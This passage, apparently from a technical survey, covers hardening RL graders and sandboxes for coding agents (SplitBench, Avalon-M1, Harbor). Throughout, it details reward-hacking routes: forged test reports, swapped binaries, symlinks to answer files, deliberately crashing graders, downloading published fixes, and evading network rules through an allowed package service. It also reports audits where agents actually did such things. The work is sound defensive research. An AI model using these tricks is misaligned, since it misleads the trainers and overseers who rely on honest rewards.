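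The adapter has 57 lines of Python and 244 lines of Go, and the Oracle has 259 lines of Python. Mistakes in the adapter can't reveal the expected values, because the adapter doesn't hold them. The Oracle, which is in the TCB, consists of two functions. `plan` reads the hidden data and divides it into what each case may access and what stays outside, and `judge` compares the results. If the original test uses random inputs, `plan` generates them from a seed that the operator keeps secret.

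`judge` is deterministic, and SplitBench stores the evidence from every case, so anyone with the hidden data can recompute a verdict. Clark and Wilson's logging rule requires the same. SplitBench also limits the modules the Oracle may import, but this only guards against an author's mistakes and would not contain a hostile Oracle.

The `polyglot-c-py` task shows why each case needs a new environment. It asks for a program that works both as Python and as C. The original tests run the Python side first and then the compiled C side in the same environment. The Python side can therefore replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer, so a candidate can pass even if its C side prints nothing. SplitBench runs the two sides in separate environments. The candidate's code may also run during the shared build, but no test inputs are present at that stage.

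Some tasks can be graded without running the candidate. In `chess-best-move`, the agent looks at an image of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The Oracle reads the captured file up to a byte limit and compares the moves with the expected ones. This is safer than running the candidate, but it can't show whether a submitted program, such as an interpreter, works.

### What a forged report can achieve

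A candidate that takes over its environment can replace the adapter and send back any message. It gains nothing by reporting that all the tests passed, because the observation has no field for a verdict. For the same reason, SplitBench rejects a candidate whose extra test file prints fake success lines for all the expected tests, although the original grader accepts it.

A forger would have to send the right values, and it first sees the questions when the case begins. It can't pass them on to a later run either, because the environment has no network access and SplitBench destroys it afterwards. If the forger guesses the answer to question $k$ correctly with probability $g_k$, and the guesses are independent, then its chance of passing is

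$$s = \prod_{k=1}^{n} g_k.$$

With 109 slicing expressions this is practically zero. For a task whose only test has a yes-or-no answer, $s$ is 1/2. If honest attempts at that task succeed 10% of the time, guessing succeeds more often, and by the slope formula given earlier, training would reinforce guessing. So a trainer who adopts this design also has to check whether the answers are hard to guess.

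There are other ways to get the values. Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE are public, along with their tests, so a model may remember the answers from its training data. A trainer would need unpublished test inputs. An author can also leak an answer by accident. In the converted chess task, a comment in the Oracle's code gave the winning move, and an attacker allowed to read the code found it. A candidate may also compute the right values without using the feature the task asked for, which an outside judge can't detect from the values alone.

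### Converting existing tasks

A design like this would be of limited use if every task had to be rewritten. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. Claude Opus 5.5 agents did most of the conversion. For each task, one agent rewrote the grading, keeping the original tests and comparisons, and a second agent looked for ways to break the result. They repeated this until the second agent had no more objections.

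A conversion entered the study only after its new grader and the original one had been tested on four kinds of candidate. Both graders had to pass the benchmark's own solution, fail an untouched workspace, and give the same verdict on plausible wrong solutions. The new grader, in SplitBench, also had to reject attacks on the grading. Of the 429 attacks across all tasks, the original graders accepted 230, including one that deleted a vulnerable file instead of fixing it. SplitBench accepted none, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because a conversion that accepted one of its attacks would have been excluded from the study.

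The median conversion took just under two hours and cost about $10 at public prices. The total cost was about $3,000, an average of nearly $17 per task, so some tasks cost far more than the median. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work and the changes made after the conversion rules were revised.

The review was necessary. The reviewers objected to 173 of the 180 conversions, and in 67 tasks at least one objection concerned security. They also approved two conversions with errors that a later round of attacks exposed, including the chess task with the answer in a comment. Each converted task adds its own Oracle, written by a language model, to the TCB. A trainer with thousands of tasks would have to decide how many of these Oracles a person should read.

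#### Agreement with the original graders

To find out whether the converted tasks still measure the same thing, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol each attempt every task twice under the original grader and twice under SplitBench. They then regraded every attempt with the other grader, using a copy of the agent's files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%.

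In five of the 18 disagreements, the original tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. In another 12, the agent had rewritten the tests to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile. The original grader ran whatever test files it found, while SplitBench used the benchmark's. The last disagreement came from a program that passes or fails depending on the order in which its parallel parts run.

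The comparison leaves out five tasks that a copy of the files can't represent, for example because the original test checks a running server. It also leaves out seven attempts that two conversions wrongly rejected because the files contained symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Counting those seven as disagreements would lower the agreement only to 98.2%. The models passed roughly as many tasks with SplitBench as with the original graders. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 tasks in each round with the original graders, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench.

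These comparisons used agents that were trying to solve the tasks. They show that the stricter grading rarely changes the verdict on ordinary work, which is useful to know before replacing a grader. But they provide little evidence about a policy that has spent thousands of episodes learning what the grader accepts.

#### Tasks that did not convert

Of the 22 tasks that failed to convert, 21 come from Terminal-Bench. Houlamy and colleagues excluded 14 of them because they don't fit the design:

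| What the task needs | Tasks | Why SplitBench can't grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Special privileges or changes to system directories | 5 | The evaluation environment grants no special privileges, and copying preserves only basic file properties |
| A running process | 3 | Only files cross from the agent's container |
| Work outside any directory that could be captured | 2 | The candidate has to come from declared directories |
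| A minimum speed | 4 | The candidate controls the environment in which it would be timed |

The other eight had more ordinary problems. Four were too large, one needed more computing power than was available, and in two the benchmark's own solution failed its tests. For the last one, a safety filter stopped the model doing the conversion.

The 14 exclusions limit what a trainer can do with this design. Setting up a server is a normal programming job, and a policy trained without such tasks would learn less about how to do them. A trainer who keeps the tasks must either accept weaker grading for them or build a trusted component that monitors the server from outside.

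#### The exception for regression tests

Most DeepSWE tasks also include regression tests, sometimes thousands per task, which check that the program's old features still work. Rewriting each test as a question with a hidden answer would have taken a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept the pass or fail that the original test runner reports. The candidate's code runs inside that test runner, so it can forge the result.

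A forgery alone doesn't pass the task, because the Oracle still checks the values that the requested feature produces. But suppose an agent adds slices correctly and breaks ordinary indexing, so `"abcdef"[1]` no longer works. The reward is 0 if the regression results are genuine, but 1 if the candidate forges them. Training on such a task could teach the policy to conceal the damage it does to existing code, which is worse than a slightly inflated benchmark score. It would probably help to convert a random sample of the regression tests properly and change the sample from time to time, since the policy could not predict which reports it could safely forge.

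### How programming contests do it

People graded hostile programs long before language models existed. Until 1994, a human evaluator at the IOI, the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students, sat at the contestant's computer, typed in the test data and checked the output on the screen. As in SplitBench, the program could only supply output, and the party that knew the right answers decided the verdict.

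*Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) describes the usual process of automatic grading, in which the grader compiles a submission, runs it on a set of inputs under time and memory limits, and checks the outputs. Mareš treats the submitted code as potentially malicious. Graders now routinely run it in sandboxes built on Linux namespaces, which restrict what a program can see, and control groups, which restrict the resources it can use. Houlamy and colleagues summarise his advice as saying that a contest should keep the trusted grading components apart from the submission and connect the two through a narrow, well-defined interface.

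University courses have the same problem. edu-ai's *aiVLE Worker*, the design document for a course grader, calls uploaded code "the most dangerous user input possible". The grader denies this code access to directories with sensitive data and lets it read only the files it needs.

Some contests put the grader and the submission in one program. At IOI 2024, the rules for most task types had the compiler combine the organisers' `grader.cpp` with the contestant's `task.cpp`, so the contestant's code shared memory with the organisers' code. This is acceptable if the organisers' code in the shared program contains no answers and the verdict doesn't depend on what that code reports, which is the same condition that applies to SplitBench's adapter.

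Contest graders can also reward speed, which SplitBench can't. They trust the kernel to measure and limit a program that has no control over its sandbox, whereas SplitBench assumes that the candidate may control everything in the container. A training system could use the contest approach for speed targets by measuring from outside the container, but the times would be noisier and it would have to trust more components.

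Contests and coding agents differ mainly in the candidate, which is the work submitted for grading. A contestant typically submits a source file, and the organisers choose the compiler, its options and everything else around the program. An agent submits changes to a whole project, which may include build settings and test configuration. Contest methods can work only after someone reduces these changes to a limited set of files, as SplitBench does when it captures the candidate.

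### Harbor's grading modes

These choices affect training because trainers use Harbor tasks for reinforcement learning as well as for benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to connect these tasks to its training library. A trainer who does this also inherits the grading mode the task's author chose.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses Harbor's shared mode, in which the tests run in the agent's container. In May, Harbor (2026) added the option of a separate sandbox for grading. Harbor copies only the files that the task's author lists into this sandbox, so running processes do not carry over. Prime Intellect, whose software can run Harbor tasks, caps these files at 32 mebibytes per attempt by default, which is a size limit of the kind derived above.

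DeepSWE already uses the separate mode. Its grader applies the agent's patch in the new container and runs the tests there, so any file the patch adds is present during grading. The agent's code runs in the same container that holds the expected answers.

Harbor narrowed this gap in October 2026 with the Rewardkit Worker, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders. The Worker is part of *Reward Kit*, Harbor's package for writing graders as Python functions or language-model judges. It runs the agent's code as an unprivileged user inside the grading container and returns the output to the grader. Like SplitBench, it follows the principle that submitted code should not report its own result.

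| Grading method | Where the candidate runs | What keeps the answers from it |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor, shared | The agent's container | Nothing, once the tests are there |
| Harbor, separate | A new container for grading | Nothing, once the tests are running |
| Harbor with the Worker | The grading container, as an unprivileged user | File permissions |
| SplitBench | A new container for each case | The answers are elsewhere |

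Like *Multi-step SWE*, the Worker depends on the kernel and on a correctly set up task image. All of a task's cases share one container. The Worker limits running time and output size, but the container's settings control memory and network access. Each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and which results to trust. The Worker's design document warns that a grader can still fail open if it relies on the program's exit code. A candidate can return the exit code for success without having done anything.

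The Worker is easier to add to an existing task, though, and it needs fewer containers. SplitBench would start four evaluation environments for each attempt at the slicing task, or 400,000 in a run of 100,000 episodes. A trainer who can't run that many could run all four cases in one environment and still keep the expected answers outside it. One case could then interfere with another, but the candidate would still have to produce the right values to earn the reward.

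## Giving the agent and the grader only the access they need

Once the agent, the tests and the judge run in separate places, a designer has to decide which files, services and records each can access. An access matrix can list those decisions, but the computer also needs a way to store and apply the matrix.

### Access lists and capabilities

An access control list stores one column of the matrix. Each file has a list of the users who may open it, and the operating system checks that list for the user's name. A capability system instead stores a row, as the set of references that one program holds. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a capability to an unforgeable ticket, because a program that presents one needs no further proof that it may use the object.

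With access lists, a program usually gets its rights from the user it runs as. Under this arrangement, called ambient authority, the program doesn't have to specify which of those rights a request relies on. If the slicing grader runs as administrator, every library it loads can also write the reward file, although only the grader needs to.

The word "capability" comes from a 1966 design for an operating system by Dennis and Van Horn of MIT. *Early Capability Architectures* describes the design, in which a process (a running program) can reach only the objects on its own list of capabilities. When a process creates a subordinate process, the new one starts with an empty list. The parent can copy capabilities to that list, specify the rights that go with them, and later remove them. It can't pass on a capability it doesn't hold.

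This arrangement was useful for debugging, because a programmer could run an untested procedure without risking other files. A test runner could use it too, by starting the agent's interpreter with an empty list and granting it two capabilities, one to read the test expression and one to return an answer. If the interpreter contained hidden code for overwriting the reward file, that code would fail, because the interpreter would have no capability for that file.

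Programs must not be able to invent capabilities. In the hardware Saltzer and Schroeder use as an illustration, every word of memory has an extra bit that marks whether the word contains a capability. Only special instructions can set the bit, and any ordinary write clears it. A program can therefore copy a capability it has but can't construct a new one from ordinary data.

Ordinary Linux containers don't work like this. (Linux capabilities are portions of the administrator's power, such as the right to set the clock, and don't refer to particular objects.) A designer can get a similar effect by running the interpreter in an environment without the answers or the reward file, as SplitBench does.

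### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy illustrates the danger of ambient authority with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded statistics. That directory also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

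The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights, which were sufficient. The compiler was a confused deputy because it had some authority from the user and some from Tymshare, and no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file.

Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could reject any file in the system directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its own authority and the user's, and soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. At one point, the rule for deciding whether a program could open a file contained fourteen logical operators.

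Capabilities remove the need for such rules. The compiler holds a reference to the statistics file, and the user passes it a reference to the file for debugging output. A user who can't write to the billing file can't pass the compiler a reference that permits writing to it. The compiler never uses its own rights to open a file the user names, because the reference that identifies the file also grants permission to write to it.

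A grader can make the same mistake as the compiler. Suppose the slicing task also asked the agent to save some sample results in `samples.txt`, and a grader with administrator rights compared that file with `expected.txt`, which the agent can't read. The agent could replace `samples.txt` with a symbolic link to `expected.txt`. The grader would follow the link, compare the expected results with themselves, and pass the agent. The agent could do this without reading the answers or changing anything outside its own workspace.

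The fix is to pass the grader an open file instead of a filename. A small program with only the agent's rights opens `samples.txt` and passes it to the grader. If `samples.txt` is a link to the answers, the program can't open it, so the grader receives nothing.

This version still relies on file permissions, which the agent can override under the slicing task's threat model. Opening the file in an environment that has no copy of `expected.txt` is safer, because the link then has no target.

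Passing the grader an open file fixes which file it reads, but a process left over from the agent's run could still change the contents. The grader should therefore receive a copy that the system makes after the agent's container has stopped.

### The access table for the slicing task

Houlamy and colleagues sort a task's materials into three classes. Public materials go into the agent's environment. Evaluation inputs, such as the program that runs the interpreter on the test expressions, go only into the environment that runs the tests. Hidden materials never leave the trusted side. A table for training also has to cover write access and the reward record, and to say when each permission ends:

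| Holder | What it can reach | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The instructions, to read; the interpreter's source, to read and write; the network, through two intermediaries | When its container stops, before the system copies the source |
| Test environment | The built interpreter, to run; the expressions for one case, to read; a channel for one message | When the case ends |
| Judge | The stored answers, the secret seed and the validated messages, to read; the right to record one reward for this episode | When it records the reward, or at a deadline |
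| Reward collector | The recorded reward, to read; a channel to the optimizer | When the optimizer has the reward |

Each component has only the access listed in the table. For example, the collector can't read the stored answers, so a bug in the collector can't reveal them.

#### Taking access back

The last column is the hardest to enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that someone who has handed out a capability can't easily cancel it, because the recipient may have stored copies in unknown places or passed them to others. Even finding out who has access could require searching the whole system.

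A system can mark a capability as impossible to copy, or keep capabilities only in memory that disappears when the process ends. Redell proposed having a capability point to an intermediate object that leads to the real one. The owner can then cancel access by destroying the intermediate object, which makes any remaining copies of the capability useless.

Open files cause the same difficulty on Unix-like systems. If a trainer removes the agent's permission to read a file, a background process that has already opened the file can keep reading it. Destroying the container is more reliable because it ends every process and closes every file. But it doesn't cancel a password that the agent has already copied to an outside service, so the agent should hold no passwords. Programs often keep passwords in environment variables. In the Avalon-M1 training run, Zarov and colleagues found that the names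 of internal services were visible in the sandbox's environment variables, but they found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

#### A right to record one reward

Write access to a reward file would give the judge more than it needs, because it could write at any time and as often as it liked. A narrower right can take the form of a one-use ticket. When the episode begins, the training system generates a long random string $k_e$ for episode $e$, stores it with a deadline $T_e$, and gives it only to the judge. To record a reward $r$ at time $t$, the judge presents a ticket $k$. The reward store accepts it only if

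$$k = k_e, \qquad \text{used}_e = 0, \qquad t \le T_e.$$

It then saves $r$ and sets $\text{used}_e$ to 1. The check and the update must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two submissions that arrive together could both pass the check before the ticket is marked as used. This can easily happen when several agents share an episode, as they did in Avalon-M1. Zarov and colleagues had to fix 24 environments there in which agents interfered with each other's files, counters or graders.

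The limit to one use also addresses a problem from that run. Some environments graded the work again each time an agent resubmitted, which let agents search for an answer by trial and error. If a task has a yes-or-no answer and the best submission counts, two submissions are enough to pass. Zarov and colleagues added a per-session latch to the environments' shared software, and 48 environments moved to that version.

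Avalon-M1's training software also ties each reward to a particular piece of the policy's output. A program called the harness runs the agents and reports their rewards. It must label each reward with an identifier that the model server returned with the output. The server keeps the exact tokens and their probabilities for training, and the harness never handles them. A faulty harness could therefore report a wrong reward, but it could not directly alter the record of what the policy wrote.

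An identifier of this kind shows where a reward belongs, but it works as a capability only if holding it also proves that the sender may assign the reward. It must therefore be impossible to guess and absent from every log or message the agent can read. The same is true of the ticket, since a random string works for anyone who copies it.

If the judge crashes before it uses the ticket, only the training system should be able to issue a new one, because a judge that issued its own tickets could record any number of rewards.

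### Network access

A designer can list the files a task needs in advance and give the agent access to only those. Access to network services is harder to limit, because permission to contact a service usually covers everything the service offers. The service also acts with its own rights, so an agent could get it to do something the agent isn't allowed to do itself, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

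#### The relay and the proxy in SplitBench

The agent needs at least a connection to the model that produces its actions. In SplitBench, a commercial provider runs the model and requires a secret key with each request. If the key were in the agent's container, the agent's code could copy it and use it elsewhere.

SplitBench therefore keeps the key in a relay that runs in its own container. The agent sends its requests to the relay, which adds the key and forwards them. The relay has the same function as Redell's intermediate object, since stopping it ends the agent's access without requiring a new key.

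By default, the relay forwards only requests for model output. The provider also offers file storage, where one run could leave data for another if both use the same account. It also offers tools such as web search, whose traffic would come from the provider's machines and bypass SplitBench's other controls.

All other traffic goes through a proxy, which allows connections only to the internet domains that the task permits. Like Tymshare's compiler, the proxy has wider access than its caller, here the agent, and receives a name from it. An allowed name might resolve to a machine inside the operator's network, which the agent could not reach directly, so the proxy rejects such addresses. It also rejects an encrypted connection if the host name given when the connection opens doesn't match the allowed one. Firewall rules stop the relay and the proxy from reaching private addresses or the machine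 that runs SplitBench, even if an agent takes them over.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts proxies of this kind as parts of a reference monitor if together they check every relevant action and the agent can't bypass them. The evidence that SplitBench meets these conditions is weaker than the evidence for its grading. Houlamy and colleagues had agents attack the grading but told them to leave the relay and the proxy alone, because the model's safeguards had otherwise stopped the attacks. The team reviewed the code of both components separately.

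#### What agents did after the history was clean

Zarov and colleagues found during training that a network connection can matter a lot. Several of their programming environments contained a software project's full history, including the published fix that the agent was supposed to write. They rebuilt the repositories so that agents could no longer reach anything added after the task's starting point.

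In one audit after this change, 24 of 66 sessions in the OpenSWE environment fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Their average reward was 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In another environment, SWE-rebench V2, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 rewards of 1.0.

From the OpenSWE averages, the 24 sessions earned about 87% of the total reward:

$$\frac{24 \times 0.58}{24 \times 0.58 + 42 \times 0.05} \approx 0.87.$$

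Training on these rewards would mostly have taught the policy to download solutions. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since the agents chose when to fetch something, and some tasks may have had fixes that were easier to find. But a gap of 0.53 is large, and copied fixes could easily produce it.

The audit also shows that the first repair only changed where the agents got the solution. In LEGO-RL, where agents could still read the published fix in the project's history, few downloaded it. If agents rarely use one shortcut, that may therefore only mean they have an easier one.

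#### Rules for each sandbox

The simplest response is to turn the network off, and Zarov and colleagues did so where they could. But some tasks need software packages or pre-trained models, and the set-up stage often requires downloading a repository. For these cases, they gave each sandbox its own egress rules, which control outgoing traffic. A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the rules, so an agent with administrator rights inside can't change them.

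A rule can depend on the host, the path (the part of a web address after the host's name) and the method, such as a request to download or to upload. For the slicing task, whose interpreter is written in Go, a policy might contain these rules in order:

1. Deny the addresses of the interpreter's own repository and its forks, which are copies that other people maintain.
2. Allow downloads from Go's public package service.
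3. Deny everything else.

The first rule is necessary because an agent could otherwise get the solution through a package service. Go's public service can deliver any later version of a public repository as if it were an ordinary package, so an agent could request the finished interpreter as a dependency. The rule has to come before the general permission for the package service, or that permission would allow the request. For similar reasons, Zarov and colleagues let agents in machine-learning tasks download models from Hugging Face but not datasets.

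SplitBench's proxy couldn't enforce the first rule because it can detect only which site a connection goes to. The Avalon-M1 proxy checks each request inside the encrypted connection, so it can allow one page on a site and block another. That makes it a larger and more sensitive part of the TCB, because it has to handle decrypted traffic correctly.

Permissions can also change during an episode. Set-up may run under broad rules, and the environment switches to the agent's rules before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old rules. Otherwise, a connection to GitHub opened during set-up might remain usable, much as a process can keep reading a file it opened before the file's permissions changed.

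The first rule in the example goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults because it lists forbidden addresses, so the agent can still reach any fork the designer misses. A more cautious design would download the required packages during set-up and give the agent the files, with no connection to the package service. This is the same fix as passing an opened file instead of a name. It works less well for open-ended tasks, in which choosing a package is part of the job.

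#### Misuse of a permitted service

Even precise rules about which services an agent may contact don't ensure that it uses them as intended. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could read a published solution on an allowed site, store data there for a later run, or attack the service itself. Checking individual requests would prevent some of this misuse, but a permitted request can still carry a hidden message. For example, an agent that may only download can encode information in the addresses it requests, and anyone with access to the service's logs can read it.

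In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions through a package service they had permission to use. To prevent this, the designer would have had to limit what the service could do for the agents. A rule restricting where the agents could connect couldn't have prevented it, because their own connections went to an approved destination.

For the slicing task, that could mean a separate package mirror for each episode, with a fixed set of files, no way to upload and no outside connection of its own. An agent that took over the mirror would gain little, since it would hold only files the agent could already download. Running a mirror for every episode takes more resources than sharing one, but it prevents agents from using the mirror to pass messages between episodes.

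## Sending the score back to the policy it judges

A separate package mirror for each episode stops agents from passing messages through the mirror, but training still carries information between episodes because the optimizer uses rewards to update the weights that produce the next attempts. Houlamy and colleagues avoid this in SplitBench, a benchmark, by reporting results only to the operator and never to the agent. A trainer can't do the same because it has to use the reward to update the policy.

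### What a failed grading run should score

Suppose the grader crashes halfway through an attempt at the slicing task. The trainer can score the attempt as 0, leave it out of the update, or grade it again. To compare these options, it helps to look at how common training methods compute advantages. They subtract the group's mean reward, as in the formula given earlier, and many also divide by the spread. *RISED* (2026), a method for training agents in several environments, uses

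$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts pass, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58.

Now suppose that an agent whose work is going to fail can crash the grader, and that the trainer discards crashed attempts. The attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58. That looks harmless, because the update does nothing to encourage the crash directly. But consider an agent that can tell its work will probably fail. With probability $p$ it crashes the grader, and otherwise it submits the work. Each failed submission makes submitting less likely in that situation, which leaves more probability for crashing. In the one-choice model used earlier, the slope is

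$$p(1-p)\,\big(0-(-0.58)\big) = 0.58\,p(1-p),$$

which is positive whenever the policy sometimes crashes the grader. The policy can therefore learn to cause errors even though no error ever earned a reward. If all six failing attempts did this, only the two passes would remain, and the training log would show a success rate of 100%.

Some training recipes discard failures that the agent caused. *PyVision-RL* (2026), which trains vision models that write and run Python code, excludes attempts whose code times out, fails or produces unusable images, because they could interrupt training. As a result, the policy receives no penalty for broken code.

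Scoring every crash as 0 removes this incentive but punishes honest attempts for faults they didn't cause. If a server fault hits one of the two passing attempts, that attempt's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and the update makes a correct solution less likely. More data won't necessarily average this out. Zarov and colleagues warn that false zeros correlate with what the agent did and so bias learning. For example, a server that drops long sessions would teach agents to stop checking their work.

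*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives an idea of how much infrastructure can matter when training on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing code. Before the servers were stable, similar runs levelled off at a score of about 47, and comparable recipes later reached 73 to 74. The paper can't separate the effect of fewer false zeros from that of fewer lost episodes, so false zeros may account for only part of the gap.

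#### Who caused the error

SplitBench counts a failure inside the candidate's environment as a wrong answer, but treats the attempt as invalid if the container software fails. *Explore More, Drift Less* applies a similar rule in training. An agent that writes an infinite loop gets 0, but if the server kills a process because another episode used up the memory, the trainer drops the affected attempt. It does this before computing the mean and standard deviation, because a false zero in those numbers would still change the other attempts' advantages.

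The rule can't be exact when the agent's code runs among the environment's processes. If it attributes an agent-caused fault to the server, the agent doesn't receive the −0.58. The paper acknowledges this, and also that nobody logged how many attempts the trainer dropped. That number is worth logging for each task, because a rising share of dropped attempts may be the only visible sign that a policy is learning to cause them.

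*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a model trained to write chip designs and programs for graphics processors. Its trainer retries grading only if the error is on a fixed list of infrastructure faults, and any other failure counts against the attempt. If the retry also produces no verdict, the trainer records −1 as a marker and leaves the attempt out. The run stops if too many verdicts are missing.

The table compares ways of handling one missing verdict in a group with two passes and five failures.

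| Treatment of the missing verdict | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Advantage of the attempt without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | +1.58 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Replace it with the mean of the others | +1.69 | −0.68 | 0 |
| Score it as 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Score it as −0.2 | +1.71 | −0.50 | −0.94 |
| Treat the marker −1 as a reward | +1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 |

*iCoder-27B* rejects the second option because an extra value at the mean shrinks the standard deviation and exaggerates every other advantage. It rejects the last because a missing verdict would then count as very bad work. (Its own formula for the standard deviation gives slightly smaller advantages than these.)

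The value of −0.2 comes from the software-engineering runs in *Explore More, Drift Less*, where an attempt that crashes, times out or produces no usable patch scores −0.2 and a patch that fails its tests scores 0. An agent that is likely to fail the tests therefore scores higher by submitting a usable patch than by submitting none. But an honest attempt also loses more if the trainer wrongly attributes a server fault to it.

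Retrying is safest if the grader always gives the same verdict on the same work. With a language-model judge or unreliable tests, each retry is another chance to pass. A candidate that can crash the grader before a failing verdict could keep getting retries until it passes or reaches the limit. The trainer should therefore retry only after faults outside the candidate's environment. *iCoder-27B* lists compiler crashes and simulation timeouts among the events that can prevent a verdict, and a policy that writes the code being compiled could probably cause both.

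#### The jail that Avalon-M1 did not require

In the Avalon-M1 run, some graders ran the agent's program in a jail, a restricted environment inside the sandbox. Zarov and colleagues considered making the jail mandatory, so that grading would stop with an error if the jail failed. They rejected this because an agent could disable the jail and turn every grade into an error, which would end the session without a grade.

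The opposite policy had already failed in one environment, where the jail had never worked and the grader had silently run the agent's program as administrator with access to the whole file system. When the jail fails now, the team still grades the work but records the failure with the result. This is reasonable because their main checks happen when the program is built, and the jail is only a second defence. A trainer who relied on the jail alone would need a stricter rule, such as testing the jail before the agent starts and scoring any later failure as 0.

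The team faced a related choice in environments where rewards can be negative. An agent that does nothing there earns 0, which beats the mean if most attempts lose. The trainer leaves out attempts with a reward of 0 to discourage inaction. This removes their positive advantage, but by the argument above, doing nothing is still better for the agent than losing.

### What a reward reveals

A reward also carries information about the hidden data. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward reveals at most one bit. The number of tests passed out of 20 can take 21 values, so it reveals at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. A separate result for each test reveals up to 20 bits. The actual amounts are usually smaller. For instance, if a policy passes 5% of the time, a pass-or-fail reward reveals about 0.29 bits on average.

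The amount of detail in the feedback can determine whether guessing works. Suppose a task has 20 tests, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer, and the agent may submit repeatedly. If it sees a result for each test, it can answer "yes" to everything and learn all 20 answers from one submission. If it sees only the number of correct answers, it can change one answer at a time and check whether the number rises or falls, which takes about 20 submissions. If it sees only a single pass or fail for the whole set, it has to find the right combination among more than a million.

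Trainers still have good reason to use counts, because an all-or-nothing reward gives a weak policy little to learn from. *SETA* (2026), the source of the virtual-display task described earlier, rewards the share of tests passed and adds 0.2 if all of them pass.

The agent normally doesn't see its reward, so it can't use it to plan its next guess. The optimizer makes rewarded guesses more likely, but this is a much slower way to search. The agent can immediately use text that the environment returns during an episode. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 environments returned some form of reference material to the model, the most widespread problem they identified. The most common routes were feedback text, internal data attached to tool results, and error messages shown so that agents could try again. SWE-rebench V2 listed every hidden test by name, with its result, after each failed submission.

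Results now contain only correctness, scores and counts. A count is enough for the one-at-a-time search, so this fix also depends on limiting how often an agent can submit work for grading.

#### Why some leakage is unavoidable

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave security researchers a strict definition of secrecy in 1982, called noninterference. It requires that a secret have no effect on anything the adversary can observe. If $R(x,h)$ is the reward for candidate $x$ with hidden data $h$, noninterference means that

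$$R(x,h) = R(x,h') \quad \text{for all } x, h, h'.$$

A grader that met this condition would give the same reward whatever its hidden tests contained, so the tests would serve no purpose. Suppose an interpreter handles only positive slice steps. It passes if all the hidden expressions use positive steps and fails if one uses a negative step. That difference makes the hidden tests useful, but it also leaks information about them. A fully correct interpreter passes any valid set of tests, so its reward leaks nothing about which expressions the test author chose. The leak comes from wrong or incomplete work, which is most of what a policy produces early in training.

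The designer can't eliminate the leak and can only try to limit it. Butler Lampson described a similar problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can block files and messages, but the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can influence the amount. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel. He also described covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, one program can send data by varying how heavily it uses a shared computer while another measures the load.

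In the slicing task, the candidate is the untrusted program, the hidden expressions are the private data, and the reward is the bill. SplitBench gives the candidate no network and destroys its environment after each case. But the candidate could still deliberately return a wrong answer whenever an expression contains a negative step, and the verdict would then reveal whether there was one. A policy has little reason to do this in training, since it would give up reward, but it might if the agent could see its result and submit again. Grading time would also be a covert channel if the agent could see it.

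Lampson's rule was that the customer should determine what goes through such channels. In training, the trusted side can allow only a small, fixed set of reward values and release each reward at a set time, so that neither an unusual number nor a delay carries a message.

#### The Ladder and the leaderboard

Machine-learning contests with public leaderboards have the same problem. Participants predict hidden labels, see their score and try again. A participant can submit many random predictions, keep those that score above chance and combine them by majority vote. The result scores well on the hidden labels but cannot predict new ones.

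Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015):

1. The organiser scores the new submission on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best score.

With a step of 0.05 and a published best of 0.40, a submission that scores 0.43 changes nothing, while one that scores 0.47 raises the published score to 0.45. The published score can rise only about 20 times, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. For $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden examples, Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best published score is, up to a constant, at most

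$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so the score stays meaningful even after a great many attempts.

In training, as on a leaderboard, a learner adapts to repeated scores from the same hidden data. But the optimizer needs rewards that differ within a group of attempts, and the Ladder would give most of them the same score. If all the rewards in a group were equal, the update would be zero. Test suites are also too small for the bound to be useful. With 100,000 attempts, the expression is about 0.9 for 20 tests, which allows almost any error, compared with about 0.13 for 10,000 hidden examples.

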